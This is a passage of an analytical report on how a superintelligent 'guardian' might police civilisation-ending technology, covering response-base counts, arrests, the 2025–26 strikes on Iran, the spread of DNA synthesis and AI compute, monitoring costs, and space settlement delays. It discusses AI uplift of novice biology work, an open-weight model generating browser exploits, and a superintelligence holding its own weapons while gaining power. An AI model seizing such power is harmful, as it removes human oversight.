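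One mistaken command could disable many machines at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. To reduce this risk, the guardian could limit any single order to 1,000 machines unless several separately built systems approved a larger one. The limit would also slow its response to an emergency that involved more machines.

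### How many response bases the world would need

An inspector or robot has to travel to the site, so somebody has to station it nearby in advance. If it moves at speed v and has a time T to get there, its base covers a circle of radius vT. Circles leave gaps unless they overlap, and even the most efficient pattern, a hexagonal grid, needs about a fifth more bases than the area alone suggests. To cover a land area A, the number of bases required is roughly

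1.21 × A / (π × (vT)²)

The table applies this to the Earth's 149 million square kilometres of land. Its middle column covers only the tenth of that land where 95 per cent of people are assumed to live.

| Travel time | All land, 200 km/h | Inhabited tenth, 200 km/h | All land, 1,000 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,400 | 140 | 57 |
| 15 minutes | 23,000 | 2,300 | 920 |
| 5 minutes | 206,000 | 21,000 | 8,300 |

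Speed and time are both squared in the formula, so arriving in a third of the time takes nine times as many bases. Vehicles that fly five times as fast need a twenty-fifth as many bases. But a vehicle travelling at 1,000 kilometres an hour is better suited to destroying a building than to inspecting it, because an inspector has to land, get inside and look around.

Existing institutions could easily build a 15-minute network. The United States alone has more than 50,000 fire stations, over twice as many as such a network would need worldwide. Fire engines often arrive in much less than 15 minutes, but only because most stations are in or near towns. An engine that averages 50 kilometres an hour covers about 4 kilometres in five minutes, so reaching all land within five minutes would take 3.3 million stations.

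Staffing looks manageable too. Keeping four officers on duty at a base day and night takes about 20 employees, so 23,000 bases would need 460,000 people and 206,000 bases would need 4.1 million. For comparison, the world would have about 25 million police officers if every country had 300 per 100,000 people, a fairly typical figure.

These counts are based on flight time alone. If a crew needs three minutes to take off and find the right door, a 15-minute deadline leaves 12 minutes of flight and requires 36,000 bases instead of 23,000. A five-minute deadline leaves two minutes of flight and requires 1.3 million bases. For the shortest deadlines, the guardian would gain more from keeping its robots ready to launch than from building faster ones.

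#### Covering only inhabited land

The middle column of the table makes the saving look larger than it would be. People live along coasts and rivers and in scattered villages, so many of the circles would include a lot of empty land. The remaining 5 per cent of people, about 410 million, would also account for 41 attempts a year in the reference case, even if no plotter moved to a remote place on purpose.

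A mixed network would work better. About 21,000 bases could cover the inhabited tenth of the land within five minutes, and another 1,400 could reach the rest within an hour. A network that reached all land within 15 minutes would need about the same total. But an hour would be too long if somebody could build a weapon in an afternoon and the guardian noticed only near the end. The mixed network also couldn't reach ships. To cover the oceans within 15 minutes, the guardian would need about 56,000 floating bases.

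#### When every crew is out

A base may have no crew available when a real alarm comes in. In the example of staged alarms, inspectors are sent to 8,200 innocent people a day. If these calls are spread evenly over 23,000 bases, each base gets one every 2.8 days. If each call takes an hour, a base with a single crew will have nobody available about 1.5 per cent of the time. Assuming that calls come at random, a base would need four crews for the chance that all are busy to be less than one in 8.2 million.

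Calls wouldn't be spread evenly. A base near Tokyo might have 30 million people within 50 kilometres and get 30 calls a day, so it would need eleven crews. Broken tags would create far more work than suspicious behaviour. If 7.5 million single tags failed every day and the guardian sent a vehicle to check each one, an average base would make 326 visits a day. At an hour per visit, more than 300,000 vehicles would be in use at all times. The spare tags described earlier would make most of these visits unnecessary.

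### Arrest

An arrest takes at least as long as an inspection, because the officers have to reach the suspect and then overpower them. It also requires legal authority, which officers today usually have only within their own country. A global guardian would need every country either to let it make arrests or to make them immediately at its request.

Arresting a person ends the attempt only if it can't continue without them. If five plotters are in five places and each arrest has a 99 per cent chance of succeeding in time, there is about a 5 per cent chance that at least one plotter stays free. Anyone still free may also hurry, as Aum Shinrikyo did when it expected a police raid. Officers would therefore have to secure the weapon and find any accomplices as well as make the arrest.

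An innocent suspect can lose their job or reputation even if the guardian releases them within a week, and an attempted arrest can get them killed. On 22 July 2005, the day after several failed bombings in London, police followed Jean Charles de Menezes from a block of flats they had linked to a suspect. They mistook him for that man and shot him dead on an underground train. The officers believed he might be about to detonate a bomb, so they thought they had no time to check. A guardian that sent robots could wait longer before using force, because losing a robot matters less than losing an officer. This would not help if the bomb could kill everybody.

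### Why governments are harder to stop

The police can arrest an individual because they are stronger and the person cannot lawfully keep them out, but a government has an army and controls who enters its territory. Iran, for example, covers about 1 per cent of the Earth's land, so roughly 250 of the 23,000 response bases would have to be there. If the Iranian government refused them, the guardian would have to send responders from further away, and the government could shoot them down.

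A nuclear-armed government can also retaliate. Suppose it has 200 warheads and the guardian has a 99 per cent chance of destroying or disabling each one. On average two would survive, and the guardian would have only a 13 per cent chance of stopping them all. To raise that chance to 99 per cent, it could fail against no more than one warhead in 20,000. This assumes that the failures are independent, but a single missed submarine could carry dozens of warheads.

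A superintelligence might find hidden missiles or interfere with the systems that launch them. But a government that noticed its launch systems failing might think an attack had begun and fire any missiles that still worked. Arresting its leaders could have the same result if officers had orders to retaliate.

Threats can still influence governments. For cases where threats fail because each state gains by striking first, Bostrom describes several forms of global governance.

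The most obvious approach is to order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons, with inspections as intrusive as necessary to guarantee that nobody rebuilds them. That would be hard to guarantee, because small errors in accounting for a large plutonium stock, as at Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, could hide enough for many bombs. Decades of effort also produced only limited disarmament, even though Bostrom estimates that getting rid of all or most nuclear weapons could have saved the Cold War powers more than $10 trillion.

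Alternatively, the governing institution could keep its own nuclear arsenal in case a state tried to break out of the agreement. A state that had secretly kept ten bombs would then face a much stronger opponent, so inspectors wouldn't have to find every bomb. This makes the demands on the sensors more realistic, but it gives the most dangerous weapons to an institution that somebody might take over.

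The remaining possibility is that one superpower becomes strong enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. Bostrom says this would "theoretically be satisfactory" as far as the vulnerable world hypothesis is concerned, but this is not an endorsement. A dominant superpower would not need an agreement, but before it became dominant, its rivals would have good reason to stop it, possibly by starting the war that the arrangement was supposed to prevent. A superintelligence that controlled its own weapons would face the same problem while it was gaining power, however good its intentions.

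### What the strikes on Iran destroyed

The best recent evidence on what force can do to a state's weapons programme comes from Iran, which has no nuclear weapons. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program* explains that Israel controlled the air but had no bombs that could penetrate deep sites such as Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. The American strikes hit Fordow, Natanz and a uranium-processing site.

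*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the attacks on Iran destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating at the time. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Post Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli Strikes* judged that the attacks had effectively destroyed Iran's centrifuge programme, but warned that Iran still had enriched uranium and centrifuges it had made but not yet installed.

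The damage seems to have lasted. In October 2026, IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the UN Security Council that his agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities since June 2025, according to NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026). This is fairly good evidence about the known sites, because satellites can show whether anyone is repairing a building, but it is much weaker evidence about equipment that Iran might have moved elsewhere.

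Israel and the United States also thought they had to use force again, and they launched a second war on 28 February 2026. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) notes that they struck a centrifuge factory at Karaj that had already been attacked in 2025.

### What inspectors can no longer account for

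Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which Business Standard's *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear sites hit in US strikes* (2026) describes as "a short, technical step" from weapons-grade material. According to the Jerusalem Post, the IAEA's measure for one bomb is about 42 kilograms at that level. This contains about 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the "significant quantity" that inspectors are supposed to be able to detect. Inspectors have lost track of Iran's entire stock, which is roughly ten times that amount.

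Nobody outside Iran can say for certain where its enriched uranium is. PISM (2026), the Polish Institute of International Affairs, reports that in March 2026 IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi said more than half of it was at Isfahan and suggested that the rest was damaged or under rubble at Fordow and Natanz. PISM infers from satellite images that Iran has not dug it up. But seven months later, Grossi told the Security Council that the IAEA could not verify that none of it had been diverted.

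The attack also prevented inspectors from making their first visit to an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had declared the plant, its fourth for enrichment, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA still did not know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

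Relations with the inspectors broke down soon afterwards. *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the Iranian news site Tabnak's Persian version of the IAEA's November report, gives the dates. The IAEA withdrew all its inspectors at the end of June 2025 for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The two sides agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo that September, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November. By late 2026, inspectors could visit only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that Iran still cites the American military threat as its reason for refusing other visits.

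The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Russia and China voted against discussing the matter, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. Scripps News' *US offers millions for information on Iran’s nuclear program* (2026) reports that the United States has offered up to $20 million for information about the programme, which President Trump says he obliterated. The offer suggests that those who attacked the programme do not know what is left of it.

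Attacks may also push future work to places that are harder to reach. *Iran said racing to build underground facility between key nuclear sites* (The Times of Israel, 2026) describes satellite images of a tunnel site where work began in December 2025. The Institute for Science and International Security, which published the images, doesn't know what the site is for but cannot rule out a nuclear purpose. In *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (The Times of Israel, 2026), Iran's nuclear chief says the country built its underground sites because of American and Israeli threats.

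The harm spread far beyond the targets. In early December 2026 the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil, was still closed. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reports that British monitors counted at least 17 attacks on ships in November, and that an American blockade had turned back 163 vessels. The American government gave several reasons for the second war, including preventing an Iranian bomb. NDTV reported that most experts thought Iran was years away from a bomb. If they were right, the war shows how much damage a government can do when it uses force on weak evidence.

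A superintelligence could have planned the strikes better, perhaps by locating the uranium beforehand or waiting a day for the inspectors to see the fourth plant. But bombing is a poor way to control material that can survive under rubble. Someone has to remove or guard it, which requires either Iran's consent or troops on the ground.

### The raid on Osirak

Israel had an easier target on 7 June 1981, when its aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. The reactor was a single large building above ground, and it had not yet started operating, so Iraq had no stock of plutonium to hide afterwards. Iraq never brought the reactor into use.

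In the following years Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret, using electromagnetic separators that inspectors discovered only after the Gulf War. Historians disagree about how far Israel's raid caused this. But destroying the reactor did not end Iraq's interest in a bomb, and the later programme was much harder to find than the reactor had been.

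## How the requirements grow as dangerous technology gets cheaper

In about twenty years, uranium enrichment plants shrank from the size of Oak Ridge to a size that would fit in a school cafeteria. Computers have spread much further, from government laboratories to large companies and universities, and then to people's pockets. If a dangerous technology followed the same path, the guardian's work would get harder at every stage.

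### From governments to individuals

The table shows roughly how the work changes as more people become able to make dangerous technology. Most figures for the number of places are estimates used earlier in this report, and the intervention windows are guesses.

| Who is able | Places to watch | Chokepoints left | Signs of a project | Intervention window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | Perhaps a few thousand large sites | Rare materials and specialised machines | Construction, heat, large purchases | Years |
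| Companies | At most 2,200 data centres with 10,000 chips each | Chip factories and their suppliers | About 14 megawatts of heat per site | Months |
| Laboratories | Perhaps 156,000 | DNA orders and some equipment | Almost nothing outside the building | Weeks |
| Individuals | 2 billion homes | None, if household materials are enough | A few seconds of suspicious footage | Days or hours |

When individuals can afford a technology that only companies could before, the number of places where someone could build it grows almost a million-fold. But a technology can keep some chokepoints as it gets cheaper. Synthetic DNA costs far less than it did 25 years ago, yet most customers still order it from companies that could check the order. As long as a project needs a scarce ingredient, the guardian can watch that ingredient instead of 2 billion homes.

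*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes the same process for AI. Training an advanced model still takes a large cluster of chips, which is fairly easy to find. As developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, governments that want to stop them have to monitor smaller clusters. Barnett thinks controls on computing power would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough. New chips would still come from a few factories, but people could use the ones they already owned.

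Some of these changes are also hard to undo. Barnett rates a trick that defeats monitoring equipment as reversible and the spread of chips to too many owners as difficult to reverse. He rates better training methods and the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Since nobody knows how much spread would be too much, he recommends acting early.

### How fast the tolerable miss rate falls

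Suppose only one person in 100,000 can destroy civilisation, and everything else is as in the reference case. Those 82,000 people would make an average of 0.82 attempts a century. The guardian could have about a 1.2 per cent chance of missing each attempt and still have a 99 per cent chance of stopping every attempt for a century. If everyone can destroy civilisation, the guardian can miss only 1.2 attempts in 10 million for the same 99 per cent chance. If the number of people who can do it doubles every two years, it will grow from 82,000 to the whole population in about 33 years.

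| Year | Share of people able | Attempts per century at that level | Largest share the guardian could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.82 | 1 in 82 |
| 10 | 1 in 3,100 | 26 | 1 in 2,600 |
| 20 | 1 in 98 | 840 | 1 in 84,000 |
| 33 | Everyone | 82,000 | 1 in 8.2 million |

A system that was good enough in year 0 would soon be inadequate. If it went on missing 1.2 per cent of attempts, the total risk would reach 1 per cent, the limit for the whole century, after about ten years. By year 22 there would be an even chance that it had failed. To keep the yearly risk constant, the guardian would have to halve its miss rate every two years. It could do this by adding an independent layer about every six and a half years, if each new layer caught 90 per cent of attempts.

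The danger also arrives long before everybody can make a catastrophic weapon. In Sotos's model, if 82,000 people can make one, that number stays constant and there is no policing, civilisation's median survival time is about 85 years. If the number doubles every two years, the median falls to ten years, and by then one person in 3,300 can make one. The guardian therefore can't wait to act until a weapon is easy enough to make at home.

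These figures assume that people willing to destroy civilisation are no more likely than anyone else to have the ability. But some might train for years to gain it. If willing people were ten times as likely as others to have the ability, each milestone in the table would come six to seven years sooner.

People might also try more often as trying gets easier. In the reference case, each willing person makes one attempt every ten years, which is reasonable for a project that takes money and planning. In the extreme case Bostrom calls "very easy nukes", anyone could build a thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon. If each willing person tried once a month, there would be about 98,000 attempts a year, and the guardian could miss only one attempt in 980 million.

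The calculation is of little use for judging the risk from governments. At the rate of willingness assumed in the reference case, a technology that only 1,000 people could use would meet the 1 per cent target with no policing. But heads of government who control nuclear weapons have rivals, allies and early-warning systems that can fail, and they may start a war without wanting to destroy the world.

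### How quickly dangerous abilities might spread

The two-year doubling time is an assumption. Nobody has measured how fast the ability to destroy civilisation spreads, because as far as anyone knows, very few people have it. The closest evidence is the prices of tools that a dangerous project might use.

#### DNA

Sequencing a human genome, or reading its DNA, cost about $100 million in 2001 and around $500 in 2022, so the price halved roughly every 14 months. Synthesis, or writing DNA, has become cheaper more slowly. Made-to-order genes cost roughly $10 per letter around 2000 and 10 cents by the late 2010s, halving in price about every two and a half years.

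Attackers would benefit mainly from cheaper synthesis. Cheap sequencing may help the guardian more than attackers, since health authorities can use it to look for new diseases in sewage. Neither price shows how many people could make a weapon, because a hundredfold fall in the price of one ingredient makes little difference to somebody who doesn't know how to use it.

#### Computing power for AI

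Developers need less computing power each year to train a model of any given ability, but estimates of the reduction vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold reduction per year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts it at about 60-fold, a figure that depends partly on subjective weights for different levels of ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

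The disagreement exists partly because developers rarely publish how much computing power they used, and the existing data are noisy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) directly compared models trained with similar amounts of computing power and found yearly rates of improvement that differed by a factor of 16.

The differences greatly affect how long chip controls would last. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, a hundred times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. If the compute required fell tenfold each year, developers could train it within the limit after two years. If it fell 50-fold each year, they could do so after 14 months, and if it halved each year, after more than six and a half years.

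The time available to intervene would also shrink. If the tenfold yearly reduction continued, a training run that takes 16 H100s two years would take them about ten weeks if it started a year later, and about one week if it started a year after that.

Small developers may not benefit as much as these estimates suggest. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from two improvements that save more computing power in larger training runs. In an example from the paper cited by Epoch AI, switching from an older kind of model to a modern one cut the computing power needed by a factor of 6.3 in a tiny training run and 26 in a run 30 times as large. A hidden cluster of 16 chips would gain less from such improvements than a large data centre, but it might gain just as much from better training data, including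 text written by larger models.

#### Models that anyone can download

Many people can skip training a model because the developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make them up, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general ability.

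The gap is similar in computer security. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated it at six to seven months in October 2026. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports a British government analysis that put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten. The true gap may be wider, because developers can tune models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make a four-month gap nearly eight months.

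Publishing a model also spreads an ability much more abruptly than a falling price does. Barnett notes that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and that the top open models, at about a terabyte, fit on a portable hard drive. If such a model could supply everything a catastrophe required, publishing it would move the world from the second row of the stages table to the last within days. No published model is known to be that dangerous, but one has already made a skilled kind of attack cheap. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn newly published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

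AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, calls the risk from releasing a dangerous model "persistent and irreversible". It sees the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to fix weaknesses with the best systems before everyone has an equally capable one. A guardian with the most capable AI in the world could find and repair software flaws almost immediately, but it could not manufacture and install billions of sensors during a four-month lag.

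### Skills that are hard to write down

A weapon can remain difficult to make even when the materials and instructions are cheap. Much laboratory skill, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and find it hard to put into words. Someone with good instructions and an AI adviser but no laboratory experience might still fail.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how far AI advice can make up for inexperience. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The three core tasks together resembled the production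 of a virus, but used a harmless one. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions but no teacher or written procedures, and they had to work out for themselves which supplies to ask for.

Four of the participants with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of those without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27 per cent to succeed with AI and 12 per cent without. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which fits the view that some skills are easier to show than to describe.

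AI did seem to help with parts of the work, as the group with access to it did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely.

The trial supports the idea that hands-on skill was a barrier in 2025, but it is weaker evidence of how long the barrier will last. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also tested mid-2025 models. The most capable of these, GPT-5, was available for only the last two weeks, and by April 2026 OpenAI had released models well ahead of it on Epoch AI's index. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst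 case.

However, the participants had advantages that an attacker might not have. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory, and they did not have to buy supplies secretly or combine the separate tasks into a complete project. The researchers had also simplified some of the tasks.

Even a substantial skill barrier may delay the problem by less than a decade. Nine of the trial's 153 participants finished, or about one in 17. If a lack of skill stopped 16 of every 17 people who could otherwise make a weapon, and the number of people with access to the technology doubled every two years, that growth would offset the barrier in about eight years. This comparison is rough, because nobody in the trial was making a weapon and a determined person could practise for much longer than eight weeks.

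Laboratory robots could eventually do the delicate work for people who never learned it. That would remove the protection that comes from needing tacit skill, but the guardian could control the robots. A robot can be programmed to report what it is making and reject certain jobs, so the guardian might find a thousand robots easier to watch than a thousand skilled biologists.

### Whether monitoring can keep up

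Monitoring gets cheaper too. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023. At that rate, the cost of using a model to interpret everyone's footage would fall from $132 per person per year to about $12 in six years. Better software may speed this up. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power did about 1.8 times as much work.

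The cost of questioning people should fall in the same way, because an AI would ask most of the questions. But other parts of the work have little to do with computing. Somebody has to replace broken tags and repair cameras, and inspectors have to travel. Drone speeds also improve more slowly than computing does. If a faster weapon cuts the time available for travel from 15 minutes to five, and drones fly no faster, the guardian needs nine times as many bases.

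Suppose the number of people the guardian has to watch doubles every D years, and the cost of watching each of them halves every H years. After t years, the total cost has changed by a factor of

2^(t/D − t/H)

The cost stays level or falls only if H is no longer than D. With the figures above, computing narrowly meets this condition, since H is 1.7 years and D is 2 years, but labour and travel do not.

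Suppose watching each able person costs $100 a year in computing and $100 a year in everything else. If the guardian knew who the first 82,000 able people were, watching them would cost $8.2 million a year in computing and the same amount in everything else. After 33 years, when everyone is able, everything else would cost $820 billion a year, while computing would cost only about $1 million if chips kept improving at the same rate. That rate of improvement is far from certain.

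That is less than 1 per cent of the world economy, and the cost would stop growing once the guardian was watching everybody. A rich world could therefore afford to guard against a technology as it spread, even if most of the costs never fell. It is much less clear that the guardian could keep halving its miss rate.

#### More false alarms

A guardian can miss fewer attempts by setting its detectors to raise the alarm more readily. Suppose the suspicion scores for harmless and dangerous days follow normal distributions with the same spread, as in the polygraph example. To miss 1.2 per cent of attempts with one false alarm per million person-days, the two averages must be 7 standard deviations apart. At that rate, watching only the 82,000 people able to make an attempt would produce about 30 false alarms a year.

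Now suppose everyone becomes able to make an attempt, and the guardian adjusts the same detector until it misses only one attempt in 8.2 million. The detector would then wrongly flag the average person on 3.3 per cent of days, producing about 270 million false alarms a day, or one per person per month. Cheaper computing would make the alarms easier to sort through, but a mistaken arrest would do just as much harm.

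To keep the old false-alarm rate, the guardian would need the averages to be 9.9 standard deviations apart. Cheap computing would help somewhat, because a larger model may interpret the same footage better. But it would not help where a dangerous project looks identical to a harmless one, and such cases become more common as cheap technology moves the work into kitchens and ordinary laboratories.

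#### How much time cheaper monitoring buys

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a related race between two countries that have agreed to pause AI development. Their computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a country that cheats can advance more quickly the longer the pause has lasted. In Gan's example, the leading country has 12 months at the start of the pause to respond to secret work by its rival, but less than six after two years. The countries need more monitoring to deter cheating as this time shrinks, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them.

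In Gan's model, halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement going for about 32 months instead of 19, while doubling the cost would make the agreement unworkable from the start. The model's payoffs and growth rates are illustrative, so these figures aren't forecasts. A guardian that could enforce its own rules would not depend on two rivals' willingness to pay, but it would face the same difficulty, because a single improvement in monitoring helps for only a limited time if the threat keeps growing.

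As the technology spreads, the guardian has to improve just as fast in every respect that could cause it to fail. If the number of attempts doubles every two years, its miss rate has to halve every two years. Its response has to get faster whenever the intervention window shrinks, and its false alarms have to stay at a level that people will tolerate. Exceeding one requirement doesn't always make up for missing another. For example, a system that can interpret a year of footage in a second will still arrive too late if the nearest drone is an hour away.

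The guardian could gain time by knowing which technologies are likely to become dangerous. Ćirković criticises Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls blindly from an urn, and proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, including how each depends on others. He admits that critics may find this too complex, but thinks people have often been wrong about what was impossible. A superintelligence would be better placed than anyone to draw such a map. With ten years' warning that a weapon would become easy to make, it could start registering machines and building bases before most people could make one.

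The guardian may also not have to keep improving forever. Bostrom describes periods of vulnerability that begin when someone discovers an easy way to cause destruction and end when protection becomes reasonably affordable. For an engineered disease, the protection might be a vaccine that works against a wide range of viruses, or cheap equipment that cleans indoor air. In the 33-year example, a good enough defence in year 20 would mean the guardian never needs a miss rate below about one in 84,000.

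## Space settlements and the delay of light

A guardian in one place can watch and command the whole Earth with hardly any delay. The delay would grow if people settled other planets, and perhaps eventually the planets of other stars.

### How far one guardian could reach

The table shows how long radio signals from Earth take to reach other places. The times to the planets vary because their distances from Earth change as they orbit the Sun.

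| Destination | One-way signal | Round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 45 minutes |
| Jupiter | 33 to 54 minutes | 1.1 to 1.8 hours |
| Saturn | 1.1 to 1.5 hours | 2.2 to 3.1 hours |
| Neptune | 4 to 4.3 hours | 8 to 9 hours |
| Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun | 4.2 years | 8.5 years |
| The far side of the galaxy | tens of thousands of years | over 100,000 years |

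Suppose a guardian on Earth controls the sensors and robots in a distant settlement. A sensor's report has to reach Earth, the guardian has to decide what to do, and its order has to travel back before the robots can move. The guardian can stop an attempt only if

round trip + decision time + local response time < intervention window

By this test, a single guardian could police the whole solar system against slow projects. In the four-step example, a plotter who starts transporting a weapon is one day from releasing it. Near Neptune, the report to the guardian and the order back would take about nine hours in total, leaving the robots 15 hours to act. Fast projects are harder to stop. If robots on Mars need 15 minutes to reach a site and Mars is at its furthest from Earth, a guardian on Earth would have almost no time to spare with a warning an hour before release, and would be too late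 with a warning half an hour before.

The Sun also disrupts radio signals between Earth and Mars for about two weeks every 26 months, when it lies almost directly between them. The reference case allows only about six and a half minutes of total outage per century, so the guardian would need relay satellites to send signals around the Sun.

Other stars are too far away for nearly every purpose. The earliest warning in the four-step example comes 58 days before release, which is long enough for a signal to travel 29 light-days and back. That distance is less than 2 per cent of the way to Proxima Centauri.

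Ćirković (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, is less worried about these delays. He calls delays of minutes or hours "rather trivial" and compares delays of years or decades to those in ancient empires. He expects serious trouble only when signals take thousands of years or more. The comparison with empires may hold for ordinary government but not for preventive policing, because a guardian that hears about a catastrophe four years late can't reverse it, whereas a Roman emperor who heard about a revolt months late could still send an army to retake the province.

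### Why help would arrive too late

Ships are far slower than signals. A ship that averaged 100 kilometres a second, about nine times the top speed of any crewed spacecraft so far, would take 26 days to cover the average distance to Mars, while a signal takes about 12 minutes. A guardian on Earth could therefore make decisions for Mars, but it would need robots already there to carry them out.

A superintelligence might need many bases on Mars. The planet has about as much surface as Earth has land, so reaching any point on it within 15 minutes at 200 kilometres an hour would take roughly 22,000. A single domed town would need only one, as long as nobody could live or work outside it unobserved.

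If a settlement at Proxima Centauri called for help, the message would take 4.24 years to reach Earth. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would then need another 42.4 years, so it would arrive about 47 years after the event. According to Gizmodo, even optimistic designs for the near future reach only a few per cent of light speed. At 3 per cent, help would arrive after about 146 years. No improvement in engines could bring the delay below 8.5 years, because neither the message nor the ship can travel faster than light.

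### Whether settling space makes people safer

The usual argument for settling space is that a disaster on one planet would leave people alive on the others. Settlement would also make the guardian's job easier, because failing to stop one attempt would no longer mean losing everybody. For example, if an engineered disease killed everyone on Mars, a quarantine could protect Earth.

Torres argues in *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018) that the settlers of different worlds would become different species, through natural selection and even more through technology that alters bodies and brains. They would also develop their own languages, religions and politics, until they could hardly understand one another. Each settlement would then have reason to treat its neighbours' defences as preparations for an attack, and some would strike first out of fear.

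On Earth, governments keep neighbours from attacking each other. Torres thinks no government could do this between stars, because its police and courts couldn't respond in time. Torres also thinks deterrence would fail, because with billions of possible attackers, a victim might not know whom to retaliate against, and an attacker with powerful enough weapons might leave nobody to retaliate.

Ćirković rejects almost every step of this argument. He thinks aggression comes from natural selection, so beings who had replaced natural selection with technology would probably be more peaceful. He also argues that an invading fleet would face enormous delays and supply problems, while the defenders would already have their forces in place. The invaders could more easily take resources from one of the billions of undefended stars. He objects that diversity will grow on Earth whether or not anyone leaves.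 If diversity justified banning settlement, it would justify suppressing freedom at home too, which he finds repugnant.

He considers weapons that could destroy a galaxy to be unreasonable speculation. Pulling all the stars of the Milky Way apart would take more energy than converting 3,000 Suns entirely into energy would release. This is a good argument against one gigantic bomb, but it barely applies to a weapon that starts small and grows by consuming whatever it reaches, which is the kind that would matter most to a guardian.

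Torres and Ćirković are partly talking about different dangers, and a simple calculation shows how both could be right. Suppose each settlement has a one in 1,000 chance per century of destroying itself, independently of the others, and a one in a trillion chance of starting something that destroys them all. With n settlements, the chance of losing everyone in a century is about

(1/1,000)^n + n × (1/1,000,000,000,000)

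The risk is one in 1,000 with one settlement and falls to its lowest, one in 200 billion, with four. After that, each new settlement adds more risk than it removes, and with a billion settlements the risk is back to one in 1,000. A very large number of settlements could undo the benefit of the first few only if some danger can spread between stars.

### Dangers that could spread between stars

Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, sorts dangers by how far they reach. Volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts and nuclear wars threaten one planet. Exploding stars and similar events can threaten several neighbouring star systems, but a civilisation spread across the galaxy would survive them. Stone is most concerned about dangers that could destroy a civilisation of any size, many of which depend on unconfirmed physics.

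A self-replicating spacecraft could land on an asteroid, build copies of itself and send them to other stars. If somebody designed these spacecraft to attack every civilisation they found, a single launch might eventually threaten the whole galaxy. Nobody has built such a spacecraft, but no known law of physics rules it out.

Physicists have proposed that strange matter, which is made partly of particles called strange quarks, could be more stable than ordinary matter. If so, a droplet of it might convert whatever it touched into more strange matter. Nobody has observed any. Stone gives it a 20 per cent chance of being a real danger.

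Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a large enough disturbance could cause vacuum decay, in which a bubble of lower-energy space expands at almost the speed of light and destroys all matter in its path. Stone puts the chance that this is possible at 50 per cent, while Ćirković calls it pure speculation. Even if space is in a higher energy state, it may be impossible to trigger the decay. Cosmic rays have collided with far more energy than any particle accelerator can produce, apparently without starting a bubble.

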